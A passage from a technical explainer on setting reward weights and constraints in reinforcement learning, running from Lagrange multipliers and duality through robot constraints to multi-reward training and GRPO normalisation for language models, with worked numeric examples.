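An upper limit on a quantity such as energy use has the same form with the signs reversed. In the four-policy example, requiring an average safety of at least 7 gives the mixture of 60% B and 40% D, with a task return of 5.6.

When the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, the designer doesn't need weights. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) describes the standard solution, a linear program whose unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. Average rewards and costs are weighted sums of these shares, so every constraint is linear. The paper's example is a wireless transmitter that must save power while keeping its average queue of unsent data below a limit. In the four-policy example, the unknowns are the shares of episodes given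 to A, B, C and D. With one constraint, a mixture of at most two deterministic policies is enough, and each further constraint can add one more policy.

### How the multiplier finds the weight

For larger problems, most methods use the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a weight of its own:

L = V₀ + λ₁(V₁ − c₁) + λ₂(V₂ − c₂) + …

The weights λ₁, λ₂, … are the Lagrange multipliers, and none may be negative. For fixed multipliers, the thresholds only subtract a constant, so maximising L is ordinary training on a weighted sum. The multipliers are therefore reward weights. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts them after measuring the policy's returns:

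new λ = max(0, λ + η × (threshold − measured return))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier moves. It rises when the policy misses the threshold and falls when the policy exceeds it. With a threshold of 7, a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of zero, the four-policy example goes as follows:

| Round | λ | Best policy | Safety | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0 | +0.7 |
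| 2 | 0.7 | B | 5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | B | 5 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | B | 5 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | D | 10 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 1.0 | B | 5 | +0.2 |
| 7 | 1.2 | B (tied with D) | 5 | +0.2 |
| 8 | 1.4 | D | 10 | −0.3 |

Round 8 returns λ to 1.1, and rounds 4 to 8 then repeat forever. Each cycle uses B three times and D twice, so the average safety is 7, the average task return is 5.6 and the average multiplier is 1.2. All three averages are correct, although neither B nor D alone is the solution.

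If every round were a full training run, the first cycle of this search would take eight runs. In practice, one policy keeps learning while the algorithm updates the multipliers every few thousand steps, so the whole search fits into a single run. The theory behind this shortcut requires the policy to learn much faster than the multipliers change.

### What strong duality guarantees

For any λ, the maximum of L is an upper bound on the best constrained task return, because the added terms never lower the return of a policy that meets the constraints. In the example, this bound is 10 at λ = 0 and falls to its minimum of 5.6 at λ = 1.2, which equals the best constrained task return. Strong duality means that the lowest upper bound always equals the best constrained task return.

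*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the result in its title under two conditions. The rewards must be bounded, and some policy must strictly exceed every threshold (Slater's condition). The proof uses the same convexity that makes mixtures of policies available, so it needs policies that can randomise. If the agent in the example had to choose a single policy, its best choice would be C, with a task return of 4, and a gap of 1.6 would remain.

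The best multiplier is also a price. It gives the task return that the agent would lose if the designer raised the threshold by one unit:

| Safety threshold | Best mixture | Task return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A 40%, B 60% | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | B | 8 | Anything from 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 7 | B 60%, D 40% | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| 9 | B 20%, D 80% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 11 | None | None | Rises without limit |

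Paternain and colleagues also bound the number of multiplier updates. For a given accuracy and step size, this bound grows with the squared distance between the starting multipliers and the best ones, whereas the number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of weights. The result assumes that training comes close to the best policy after every update, and it covers the value of the upper bound, not the quality of the last policy.

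Neural networks weaken strong duality because they can only approximate most policies. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and the multiplier is 1.2. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total of 0.01 in every state, the loss is at most 2.2 on returns of up to 100. Paternain and colleagues caution that most networks in use are less flexible than this, since they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

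One test of the theory used a grid where an agent must reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When the program found the exact best path for each multiplier, the duality gap fell effectively to zero. With a single learning step per update, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. When the policy had to treat large blocks of squares alike, the agent never learned a successful route.

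### Why the last policy may be the wrong one

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which stopping the algorithm at any point returns a bad policy. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves is optimal. If both multipliers are below 1, however, the policy that maximizes the weighted reward spends half its time at the base. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at the corresponding site forever. If both equal 1, all policies score the same.

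They conclude that constraints can solve problems that fixed weights cannot. This is compatible with the convexity result of Lu, Herman and Yu, since the right policy is optimal when both weights are 1. However, every other policy is also optimal at those weights, so maximizing the weighted reward doesn't single out the right one.

One remedy is to save the policies from many rounds and draw one at random for each episode. In the four-policy example, the designer would save the five policies from one cycle. The designer has to keep the policies separate, because averaging their networks' parameters does not generally average their behaviour. Storing many large networks can be impractical.

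Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train one policy that takes the multipliers as an input, like a weight-conditioned network, and keep updating the multipliers after deployment. Each multiplier then tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. If some policy exceeds every threshold, rewards are bounded and the measured returns are unbiased, the agent's long-run averages meet the constraints with probability one. The loss in task return is at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible gap between a reward and its threshold.

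In the four-policy example, the constant B is 7, so a step size of 0.1 guarantees a loss of at most 2.45. The actual loss is zero. With a step size of 1, the agent would cycle through policies A, D, D, B and D. Average safety would still be 7, but the task return would drop to 4.8, and one episode in five would have zero safety.

In tests of the method, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met every requirement. The method suits an agent that works continuously, such as a patrol robot, but not a designer who must hand over one fixed policy for inspection.

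### Keeping the multiplier steady

When a policy takes time to relearn, the cycles grow larger. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' experiments, the agent changed its behaviour about 8,000 rollouts after a multiplier passed the point at which it should have done so, and the multiplier kept rising in the meantime. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly also leaves the policy violating its constraints.

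A common fix is to use a PID controller, borrowed from control engineering. The basic update adds up past shortfalls, which engineers call integral control. A PID controller also responds to the present shortfall (the proportional term) and to how fast it is changing (the derivative term). According to *CSPO* (2026), these two extra terms are meant to reduce oscillation and overshoot, but they add settings to tune. The version it describes also divides the objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the rewards from becoming huge. The safety weight s from the four-policy example is then λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 1.2 gives s = 6/11.

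The extra settings can greatly affect the violation rate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes a rival controller, varied the strength of the derivative term on two simulated driving tasks. On the first, the violation rate was 51% at a strength of 1 and 99.8% at 0.001. On the second, it was above 99% at all three strengths tested. A designer who switches to constraints may therefore have to search over controller settings instead of reward weights.

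Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the instability to the Lagrangian. For a fixed policy, L is a straight line in λ, so its minimum is at zero or at the largest value allowed. Small steps slow the swing between these extremes but don't remove its cause. Their method replaces the line with a curve whose minimum can lie between the extremes, and they report that it kept average costs within budget in all six settings tested.

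### Five constraints for a game character

Roy and colleagues, whose grid of 343 fixed-weight runs produced no usable policy, made thresholds easier to set by using indicator costs. An indicator cost is 1 when the agent shows a certain behaviour at a step and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of steps with that behaviour. The designer can then write "in lava at most 1% of the time" without first learning the range of the costs. Besides the three requirements from the grid searches, the researchers limited time off the ground to 40% of steps and speeding to 1%.

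They also normalised the multipliers and the weight on the main reward to sum to one. To test this, they trained an agent for 7.5 million steps with an impossible requirement, never touching the ground, and then for 2.5 million steps with a feasible one. Learning stayed stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier kept growing, the network's value estimates diverged and performance collapsed. Normalisation does not make an impossible requirement achievable, so the designer should still check the threshold if a multiplier keeps rising.

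The agents satisfied each of the five constraints when it was imposed alone. With all five imposed at once, they learned to satisfy them but failed completely at reaching the goal. While constraints remain unmet, their multipliers take up nearly all the weight and leave little for the main task. Once the agent has found a trivial behaviour that satisfies every constraint, it may have to violate some of them temporarily to find a better behaviour.

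Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding success as a sixth constraint, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. As long as the agent fails, the multiplier on success rises too, until it is comparable in size to the others. The agents then met all the constraints and completed the task. They learned even faster when the success multiplier could also raise the weight on the main reward, which gives feedback for every step towards the goal instead of only on arrival.

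Each of these agents used about 1% as many training steps as the large grid. The method also worked with four behavioural constraints in a much larger game world, where training took up to 50 million steps and the success threshold was 80%. The researchers say their approach needs little or no tuning, but this applies to the thresholds, and they used different step sizes and update intervals for the multipliers in the two worlds. Each test during training used only ten episodes, far too few to confirm a 99% success rate.

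### Constraints on real robots

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the main reward. Their robot, which has six telescopic legs with wheels, had to stand up from an arbitrary pose. The requirements covered the final position of each leg, falling over, hitting the floor with the body, swinging a leg too fast and ending up tilted. All the multipliers started at zero, and the algorithm updated them every 5,000 iterations during a million-iteration run.

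Ishihara and colleagues tried five hand-written rewards, and none got the simulated robot into the target pose. Training with only the pose and falling constraints succeeded. Five attempts are few, and they do not claim that no reward could work. With a policy trained in simulation under every constraint, the real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried, including nine chosen to be difficult.

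Adding the tilt constraint cut the average final tilt from about 4° or 5° to less than 0.1° in both directions. Other requirements were harder to enforce. The policy with all the constraints still had a body-contact rate of 0.6% against a limit of zero, no better than the 0.5% of a policy trained without the contact constraint. The learning algorithm also mattered, since a constrained version of PPO failed to learn the task. The approach also needs a task with a clear end state, so a robot that should walk as fast as possible still needs a reward for speed.

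These methods can break their constraints during training, which is dangerous for a robot that learns in the real world. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) proposes ROGER, which calculates the weights directly from how close the robot is to each limit. ROGER divides a cautious estimate of each penalty by its threshold and squares the result to get that penalty's weight. The main reward gets whatever is left of a total weight of 1. With a tilt limit of 10° and estimated tilts of 5° sideways and 5° forwards, each penalty gets a weight of 0.25 and speed, the main reward, gets 0.5. If the squares add up to 1 or more, speed gets no weight and the penalties share the total in proportion.

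They compared ROGER with other methods on a simulated 60 kg four-legged robot over 500 training episodes. These three kept violations close to zero throughout training:

| Method | Final speed | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 in 50,000 steps |
| CRPO, which trains only on the penalty when a limit is exceeded | About 0.3 m/s | 0 in 25,000 steps |
| Fixed weights chosen by grid search | About 0.3 m/s | 3 in 25,000 steps |

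Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong describe ROGER's speed as 50% greater, but by these figures it was about double. A method that updated its multipliers gradually let the robot tilt by around 20°. The physical robot completed all five trials with ROGER without falling. Each trial took about an hour, and the robot reached 0.3 m/s after 250 episodes.

The stability argument for ROGER assumes that the ideal behaviour incurs almost no penalty and that small changes to the policy do not destabilise the robot. A one-legged hopping robot breaks both assumptions. With ROGER, this robot hopped 20% further than with the default weights and used 57% less torque, but ROGER could not rule out falls. ROGER also reduces the weight on the task well before the robot reaches a limit. This is sensible for avoiding falls, but it would waste performance if the designer were happy for the agent to go right up to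 the limit.

### Strict priority without a threshold

A threshold of 10 in the four-policy example would produce D, the safest policy, but the designer would have to know that 10 is achievable. Lexicographic training doesn't require this knowledge because it maximises the rewards in strict order of importance. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed two families of algorithms for this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

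Methods in the first family learn a separate estimate of future return for each reward. In every state, the agent keeps the actions whose estimated safety is within a tolerance τ of the best and picks the one with the highest task estimate. Suppose three actions have safety estimates of 5.000, 4.995 and 3, and task estimates of 1, 6 and 9. With τ = 0.01, the agent takes the second action. With no tolerance, it would take the first, losing 5 in estimated task return for a safety difference of 0.005 that may be only estimation error.

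Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to the right policy in finite environments with bounded rewards, given suitable learning rates and enough exploration. The tolerance τ must also be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, a difference the designer rarely knows. For any other tolerance, the eventual loss on the top reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 1.

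The second family uses Lagrange multipliers. It first trains the agent on safety and records the level reached, then trains on the task with that level, minus a small tolerance, as the safety threshold. With a tolerance of 0.5, the four-policy example would give a mix of 10% B and 90% D, with returns of (2.6, 9.5), and the result approaches D as the tolerance shrinks. The algorithm combines these steps in one run by giving lower-ranked rewards slower learning rates. Neither family guarantees safety while the agent is learning.

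### Thresholds are choices too

One objection to constraints is that they only replace one set of numbers with another, since the designer still has to choose thresholds. Roy and colleagues note that an earlier study first had to train an agent without constraints to find sensible values. A threshold may be too strict to meet or too lax to prevent unwanted behavior.

A threshold is usually easier to choose than a weight, because it describes behaviour people can observe. It also stays correct when other parts of the problem change. If the task reward changed, a designer using fixed weights would have to redo the search, but a requirement of "at most 1% of the time in lava" would still apply. If the units of the safety reward changed, the threshold would need only a simple conversion, and the multiplier would adjust during training.

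The multiplier also helps the designer revise a threshold. At a threshold of 7, a multiplier of 1.2 means that requiring one more unit of safety would reduce task return by 1.2 units, and the designer can consider whether the extra safety is worth that loss. If the rate of exchange between the objectives is already known, as in the transport operator's case, a weight is the more direct choice.

### What an average can hide

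The more serious objection is that these constraints limit only averages. In the Craftax experiment, agents with nearly the same average differed in how often they broke a per-episode limit. In the four-policy example, following D in 70% of episodes and A in the other 30% also gives an average safety of 7, even though the episodes that follow A have a safety of 0.

A designer can make the limit reflect individual episodes more closely by adding a cost of 1 at the end of any episode whose safety return is below 7. The average cost is then the share of violating episodes, and the agent needs its running totals to predict the cost. This limits how often violations happen but not how severe they are, so the agent gains most by making the permitted ones as severe as possible. With a limit of 1%, the best mixture in the example uses C in 99% of episodes and A in the other 1%, for a task return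 of 4.06.

This changes if the cost is the size of the shortfall, measured in units below 7. If the average cost may not exceed 0.02, the best mixture uses B instead of A in 1% of episodes. The task return barely changes, at 4.04, but the worst episodes have a safety return of 5 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues also point to methods that constrain the average of the worst episodes, known as the conditional value at risk.

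A limit of zero leaves practically no room for violations, but no policy can then stay strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails. The multiplier can also never decrease, because the violation rate cannot fall below zero. Ishihara and colleagues set limits of zero on falls, body contact and fast leg swings, and the multipliers on contact and swings rose throughout training. A small positive limit, such as 0.1%, lets the multiplier decrease when the violation rate is below the limit, but the designer then has to accept that rate of violations.

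## Language models: balancing several rewards when training is too costly to repeat

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then, through reinforcement learning, to give answers that earn higher rewards. Some of these rewards come from reward models, which are networks trained on people's choices between answers to score qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Others come from short programs that check whether an answer is correct or measure its length. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), developers commonly set the weights on these rewards by hand and keep them fixed throughout training.

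Searching for better reward weights is expensive because every training run needs costly hardware. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), training a model with eight billion parameters on a set of maths problems took at least 14 hours on eight H200 GPUs. A three-objective grid with a step of 0.1 has 66 weight vectors, so training once with each would occupy the same machine for over five weeks. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to try new weights without a new run, such as combining finished models, adjusting the weights during a single run, or including the reward weights in the model's prompt.

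### Averaging finished models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of a model on each reward and then averaged the copies' parameters, the numbers that define a neural network. With two copies, whose parameters are θ₁ and θ₂, the new model is:

θ = (1 − m)θ₁ + mθ₂

Each mixing weight m between 0 and 1 gives a different model, and the designer picks a value by testing several on validation examples. The method needs only one training run per reward, however many mixes the designer tries.

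Averaging networks' parameters does not generally average their behaviour, so the method relies on an assumption called linear mode connectivity. It requires that, for every mix, the averaged model earns at least the same weighted average of the copies' returns on each reward. If the copies are policies A = (10, 0) and D = (2, 10) from the four-policy example, the averaged model at m = 0.5 must earn at least (6, 5).

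That is a modest requirement, since tossing a coin between A and D also earns (6, 5) on average, and B does better, with (8, 5). Rame and colleagues therefore need a second, stronger hypothesis, that the averaged models cover the Pareto front. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic, a simplification that is reasonable while the copies' parameters stay close together. Starting every copy from the same pre-trained model helps keep them close. Connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch, and there is no full theory of when it holds.

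In the experiments, the averaged models did about as well as models trained on weighted sums of the rewards. One test used LLaMA-7b to summarise text, with one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The score was the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and the weighted runs scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The two methods tied on image captioning. On a simulated walking robot, one run with equal weights slightly beat the averaged models.

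Many of these rewards were closely related. For several text tasks, the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Averaging the copies is riskier when their rewards conflict.

### Searching over mixes of models

Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a harder combination of objectives in *EMORL*. Their model writes a counsellor's reply to a patient, which should reflect what the patient said, show empathy and be fluent. They trained three copies of T5-base, a small language model with 220 million parameters, on one objective each. EMORL combines the copies' last hidden states, the lists of numbers from which a model computes its next token. It multiplies each copy's list by a mixing weight between 0 and 1, adds the weighted lists and uses the sum to choose the next token.

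The table shows automatic scores on the main dataset, with 1 as the maximum. The last column shows how two mental health experts rated fluency across both of the study's datasets.

| Method | Reflection | Empathy | Fluency | Mean | Fluency, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One run with equal reward weights | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
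| Averaged parameters | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| EMORL | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

Averaging the parameters made the model less fluent than it was before any reinforcement learning. EMORL avoided most of this damage but still did worse than a single run on the weighted sum. The experts rated every trained model less fluent than the original, although the automatic fluency score had risen for two of the three. That score measures how predictable the text is to another language model. This is evidently a poor substitute for a reader's judgement, and no search over mixes could fix that problem.

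Kong and colleagues searched for the mixing weights with a coarse-to-fine grid. The search starts with the values 0, 0.5 and 1 for each of the three weights, which makes 27 mixes. It then finds the cube of eight neighbouring mixes with the highest total score, places a new grid of 27 inside it with half the spacing, and repeats. After five levels, the spacing is 1/32 and the search has made 5 × 27 = 135 evaluations, compared with 32,768 for a full grid. Eight of the 27 points at each new level are corners already scored, so saving those results would reduce the total to 103.

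Each evaluation uses a finished model and requires no training, so it takes little compute. The number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With eight objectives, five levels would take 32,805 evaluations, about as many as the full grid takes with three objectives.

EMORL's three training runs used 25,154 examples in total, and the search used about 4,300 more, or 32 per mix. The run with equal reward weights used 23,398, so EMORL needs more data than an ordinary run to produce its first result. Kong and colleagues report a lower figure for EMORL, 17,529, which counts only the longest of the three training runs on the grounds that all three can happen at once. EMORL saves data starting with the second set of preferences, which requires another search but no more training.

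The coarse-to-fine grid works only if good mixes lie near other good mixes. Kong and colleagues say that the best mixes consistently appeared in higher-performing regions, and their counselling results support this. In each of five sets of models, the best weight was between 0.78 and 1 for the reflection model, between 0.5 and 0.72 for the empathy model and at most 0.125 for the fluency model.

If the scores have two peaks, a coarse-to-fine search can discard the higher one at the first step. Suppose there is a single mixing weight, and the values 0, 0.5 and 1 score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The search keeps the upper half and never returns to the lower one, even if a weight of 0.2 would have scored 0.9. The search can also miss a single peak if it is narrow. In the four-policy example, the extra policy E = (4, 8.4) is optimal only for safety weights between 0.541 and 0.556. Even if the search chooses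 the correct half at each step, it tests 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.53125, all outside that range.

Bayesian optimisation does not need this assumption, but in Kong and colleagues' tests it took an average of 1,034 evaluations to find similar mixing weights, with a standard deviation of 423. They attribute this to local optima and the randomness of the search. This is weak evidence against the method in general, because they counted how many evaluations it needed to reproduce the grid's answer. Comparing the best score each method reaches after 135 evaluations would be more useful. Bayesian optimisation is also designed for cases where each evaluation takes a lot of time or compute, and here each one needs only a small batch of generated replies.

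### What single-reward models can leave out

Even perfectly trained single-reward models may not contain the information needed to balance the rewards. Suppose a model can give three answers, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (x, x). For any x below 1, the best model for the first reward always gives the first answer, and the best model for the second reward always gives the second. With equal weights, these two answers score 0.5 and the third scores x, so the third is the best choice if x is 0.6 but not if x is 0.4. Each single-reward model is the same in both cases, so no method of combining them can give the best answer in both.

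*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) proves a more general result of this kind. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. For some forms of this penalty, every method that uses only the starting model and the models optimal for each single reward fails in some cases. The proof excludes penalties based on a "barrier" function, whose slope becomes infinite as an answer's probability approaches zero. These include the most widely used penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

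With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal model for reward Rᵢ gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(Rᵢ/β). No answer's probability falls to zero, so a little of the missing information remains. The designer can obtain the exact optimal model for the weighted sum by raising each single-reward model's probabilities to the power of that reward's weight, multiplying them together and rescaling the products to sum to one.

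In the three-answer example, suppose β is 0.1 and all answers start out equally likely. Each single-reward model then gives the third answer a probability of 1.8% if x is 0.6 and 0.25% if x is 0.4. Combining the models with equal weights raises these probabilities to 58% and 16%. The calculation depends on small probabilities that real training may not get right. Language models also choose one token at a time, and combining probabilities token by token only approximates the formula for whole answers. When Kong and colleagues combined their three models' token predictions in a simple way, the mean score was at most 0.59 and fluency fell to 0.16.

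### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues use a single training run and change the rewards during it. Their models solve maths problems and earn a reward of 0 or 1 for each of three objectives. Accuracy requires the correct final answer. Conciseness depends on how the answer's length compares with the recent average, and clarity requires words that mark the steps, such as "first" and "second".

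The first of their two methods leaves the designer's weights alone and multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor that depends on progress. After each training step, the program tests the model on validation problems. It then calculates how much hypervolume the new result adds to the best results so far. If this gain is ΔHV, the factor for the next step is:

factor = 0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV)

The factor is 0.5 when there is no gain, 0.65 for a gain of 0.1 and never more than 2. The model therefore learns more strongly after a step that improved the front. The factor doesn't change the relative weights of the objectives, so the designer still has to choose them.

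Lu and colleagues compared this method with fixed weights, using three weight vectors and three learning algorithms. In four of the nine comparisons, the method's average result was better on all three objectives. In the other five, it was better on some and worse on others. The number of training steps hardly changed.

The second method does adjust the weights. For each objective i, the program computes the gradient **g**ᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that objective fastest. It then updates the weight:

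new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where Iᵢ = **g**ᵢ · (**g**₁ + **g**₂ + …)

The constants η and μ control the size of the update, and the program rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large, which suggests the model can still improve a lot on it, or if improving it also improves the others.

In tests with Qwen3-8B, this method produced shorter and clearer answers than any of the three fixed weight vectors, with all three learning algorithms. With GRPO, a widely used algorithm, answers averaged 650 tokens, compared with 831 for the shortest fixed-weight result, and accuracy matched the best fixed-weight result at 0.836. Accuracy was higher than with any fixed weights under a second algorithm (0.802 against 0.764) but slightly lower than the best under a third (0.820 against 0.830). The model quickly learned to be brief, so the weight on conciseness soon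 fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost moved to accuracy.

The method reached its best results in about six fewer training steps on average, out of roughly 70, but its runs took 24 hours, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method. All these results are averages over the Pareto-optimal versions of the model saved during a run, whereas a designer has to deploy one version. Lu and colleagues also found limited gains in some other models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These models lost accuracy whenever their answers became shorter.

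This way of setting weights could be dangerous for a safety objective, because it can lower the safety weight when safety conflicts with the task, which is when a designer most needs that weight to be high. Suppose the task gradient is (3, 0) and the conflicting safety gradient is (−2, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), so I is 3 for the task and −1 for safety. If η/μ is 0.1 and both weights start at 0.5, the safety weight falls to 0.40 after one update.

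The update behaves this way because it aims for the greatest total improvement, counting each objective equally. Lu and colleagues intend it for cases where nobody has stated a preference between the objectives. They prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes add up to a finite total. This keeps any weight from falling to zero, but it does not show that the final weights are good. A designer who must meet a required level of safety can use Lagrange multipliers instead.

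### Putting the weights in the prompt

Language models can also be weight-conditioned. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) defines the aim as producing a response that depends on both the user's prompt and the preference weights.

The simplest way to supply the weights is to write them in the prompt, which requires no change to the model's architecture. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the prompt begins with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". At each training step, the program draws a new weight vector, writes it into the prompt and uses it to calculate the reward for the response. The weights come from an adversarial distribution, which adapts during training to challenge the model.

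*One Model for All* (2026) also places a list of preferences at the start of the prompt, but it trains the model to make its rewards match the list by reducing the squared difference between them. An entry of 0.8 for harmlessness is therefore a target score rather than a weight, so a designer who switches between the two systems cannot keep the same numbers.

Searching for weights with a conditioned model resembles EMORL's search, since evaluating each candidate requires generating a batch of test answers instead of running training again. The designer should check that changing the weights has the intended effect, for example by raising the harmlessness percentage in steps and measuring whether harmful answers become rarer. If users can edit the weights, they can lower the harmlessness weight, so a developer may need to lock it in the prompt or set a minimum.

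### Why the stated weights may not be the ones that count

A designer who trains on a weighted sum also has to know how the learning algorithm transforms that sum. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

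Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt, and helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5. The table compares two ways of calculating the advantages. The first adds the weighted rewards and then normalises the sum. The second normalises each reward separately and then adds the results with the same weights.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
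|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1.09 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.72 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1.53 | 1.17 |

Adding first makes answer 3, which is harmful, more likely, and makes the harmless answer 1 the worst of the four. Normalising first puts answer 1 in second place and discourages both harmful answers. The reason is that the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2.24 and the harmlessness scores only 0.5. Girgis and colleagues give the general rule for the weight that each normalised reward receives when the rewards are added first:

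effective weight = stated weight × (standard deviation of that reward) / (standard deviation of the sum)

Here the effective weights are 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness, although the designer chose equal weights. The effective weights also change from prompt to prompt, depending on the spread of the scores.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer meant. If a unit of helpfulness is worth as much as a unit of harmlessness, adding first is correct for this prompt, because answer 3 has a total reward of 6 and answer 1 has only 3. Normalising first discards that equivalence. It suits a designer who meant the weights as shares of influence and whose reward scales are arbitrary, as those of reward models often are.

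Normalising first also makes a failure count for more when it is rare within the group. If one of eight answers fails a pass-or-fail test, its normalised score is −2.65, but if four fail, each gets −1. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original weighted objective.

Lu and colleagues' hypervolume method multiplies every reward in a group by the same factor. This multiplies the group's standard deviation by that factor too, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor and the advantages do not change. Unless their version of GRPO leaves out the division, the hypervolume factor has no effect with that algorithm. Their three GRPO comparisons, including one of the four clear successes, would then reflect only chance differences between runs.

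*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately because adding them first can erase differences between answers. Suppose each group has two answers, and each answer can earn one point for format and one for correctness. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, GRPO normalises both pairs to −1 and 1. An answer that passes both tests then earns no more credit than one that passes a single test. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, calls this reward collapse.

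GDPO gives −1 and 1 for the first group and −2 and 2 for the second. It then normalises again over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. In a tool-calling task, where a model must call outside programs in the correct format, GDPO improved both format and correctness. Other researchers have adopted it. *APE* (2026) uses it for a model that improves image prompts, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for one that answers questions by searching.

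### Constraints for language models

The order of adding and normalising rewards matters more when Lagrange multipliers set the weights. If the algorithm adds first, raising one multiplier changes the standard deviation of the sum, which changes the influence of every other reward. Constrained GRPO, a method by Girgis and colleagues, therefore normalises first, so that each multiplier directly sets the weight on its own normalised constraint.

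They tested both orders on a driving benchmark, using a three-billion-parameter model that reads images and plans a car's path. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and falls to zero for any scene in which the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, goes the wrong way or ignores a traffic light. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.651 on real scenes. After training, it scored:

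| Weights | Adding first | Normalising first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Fixed, with 0.8 on staying in the drivable area | 0.463 | 0.623 |
| Set by Lagrange multipliers | 0.743 | 0.774 |

Normalising first gave a better score in every row, but replacing fixed weights with constraints made a larger difference. All four fixed-weight models drove worse than the model they started from. When the weight was 0.8 and the rewards were added before normalising, the car stayed in the drivable area in 64% of scenes, down from 79% before training. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so a search might have found better ones. The best model trained with constraints stayed in the drivable area in 93% of scenes, short of the 99% target.

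They also trained models to give short answers to school maths problems, with correctness and two format rules as constraints. With a seven-billion-parameter model, 89% of answers were correct when the algorithm normalised before adding, compared with 73% when it added before normalising. Part of this gain came from longer answers, which averaged 257 tokens instead of 120. GDPO, which also normalises first but has no constraints, got 77% correct with an average of 127 tokens. Separate normalisation alone therefore does not stop a model from sacrificing correctness for brevity.

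*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) similarly applies constraints to language models, maximising one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds.

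## Sensitivity analysis: how far the weights can move before behaviour changes

Weights that produce good behaviour may change after the designer sets them. Someone may rescale a reward, the owner may revise a priority, or an algorithm that normalises rewards may shift the effective weights. Sensitivity analysis measures how far the weights can move before the behaviour changes. The designer does it after the search, when there is a specific policy to preserve.

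### The region where a policy stays optimal

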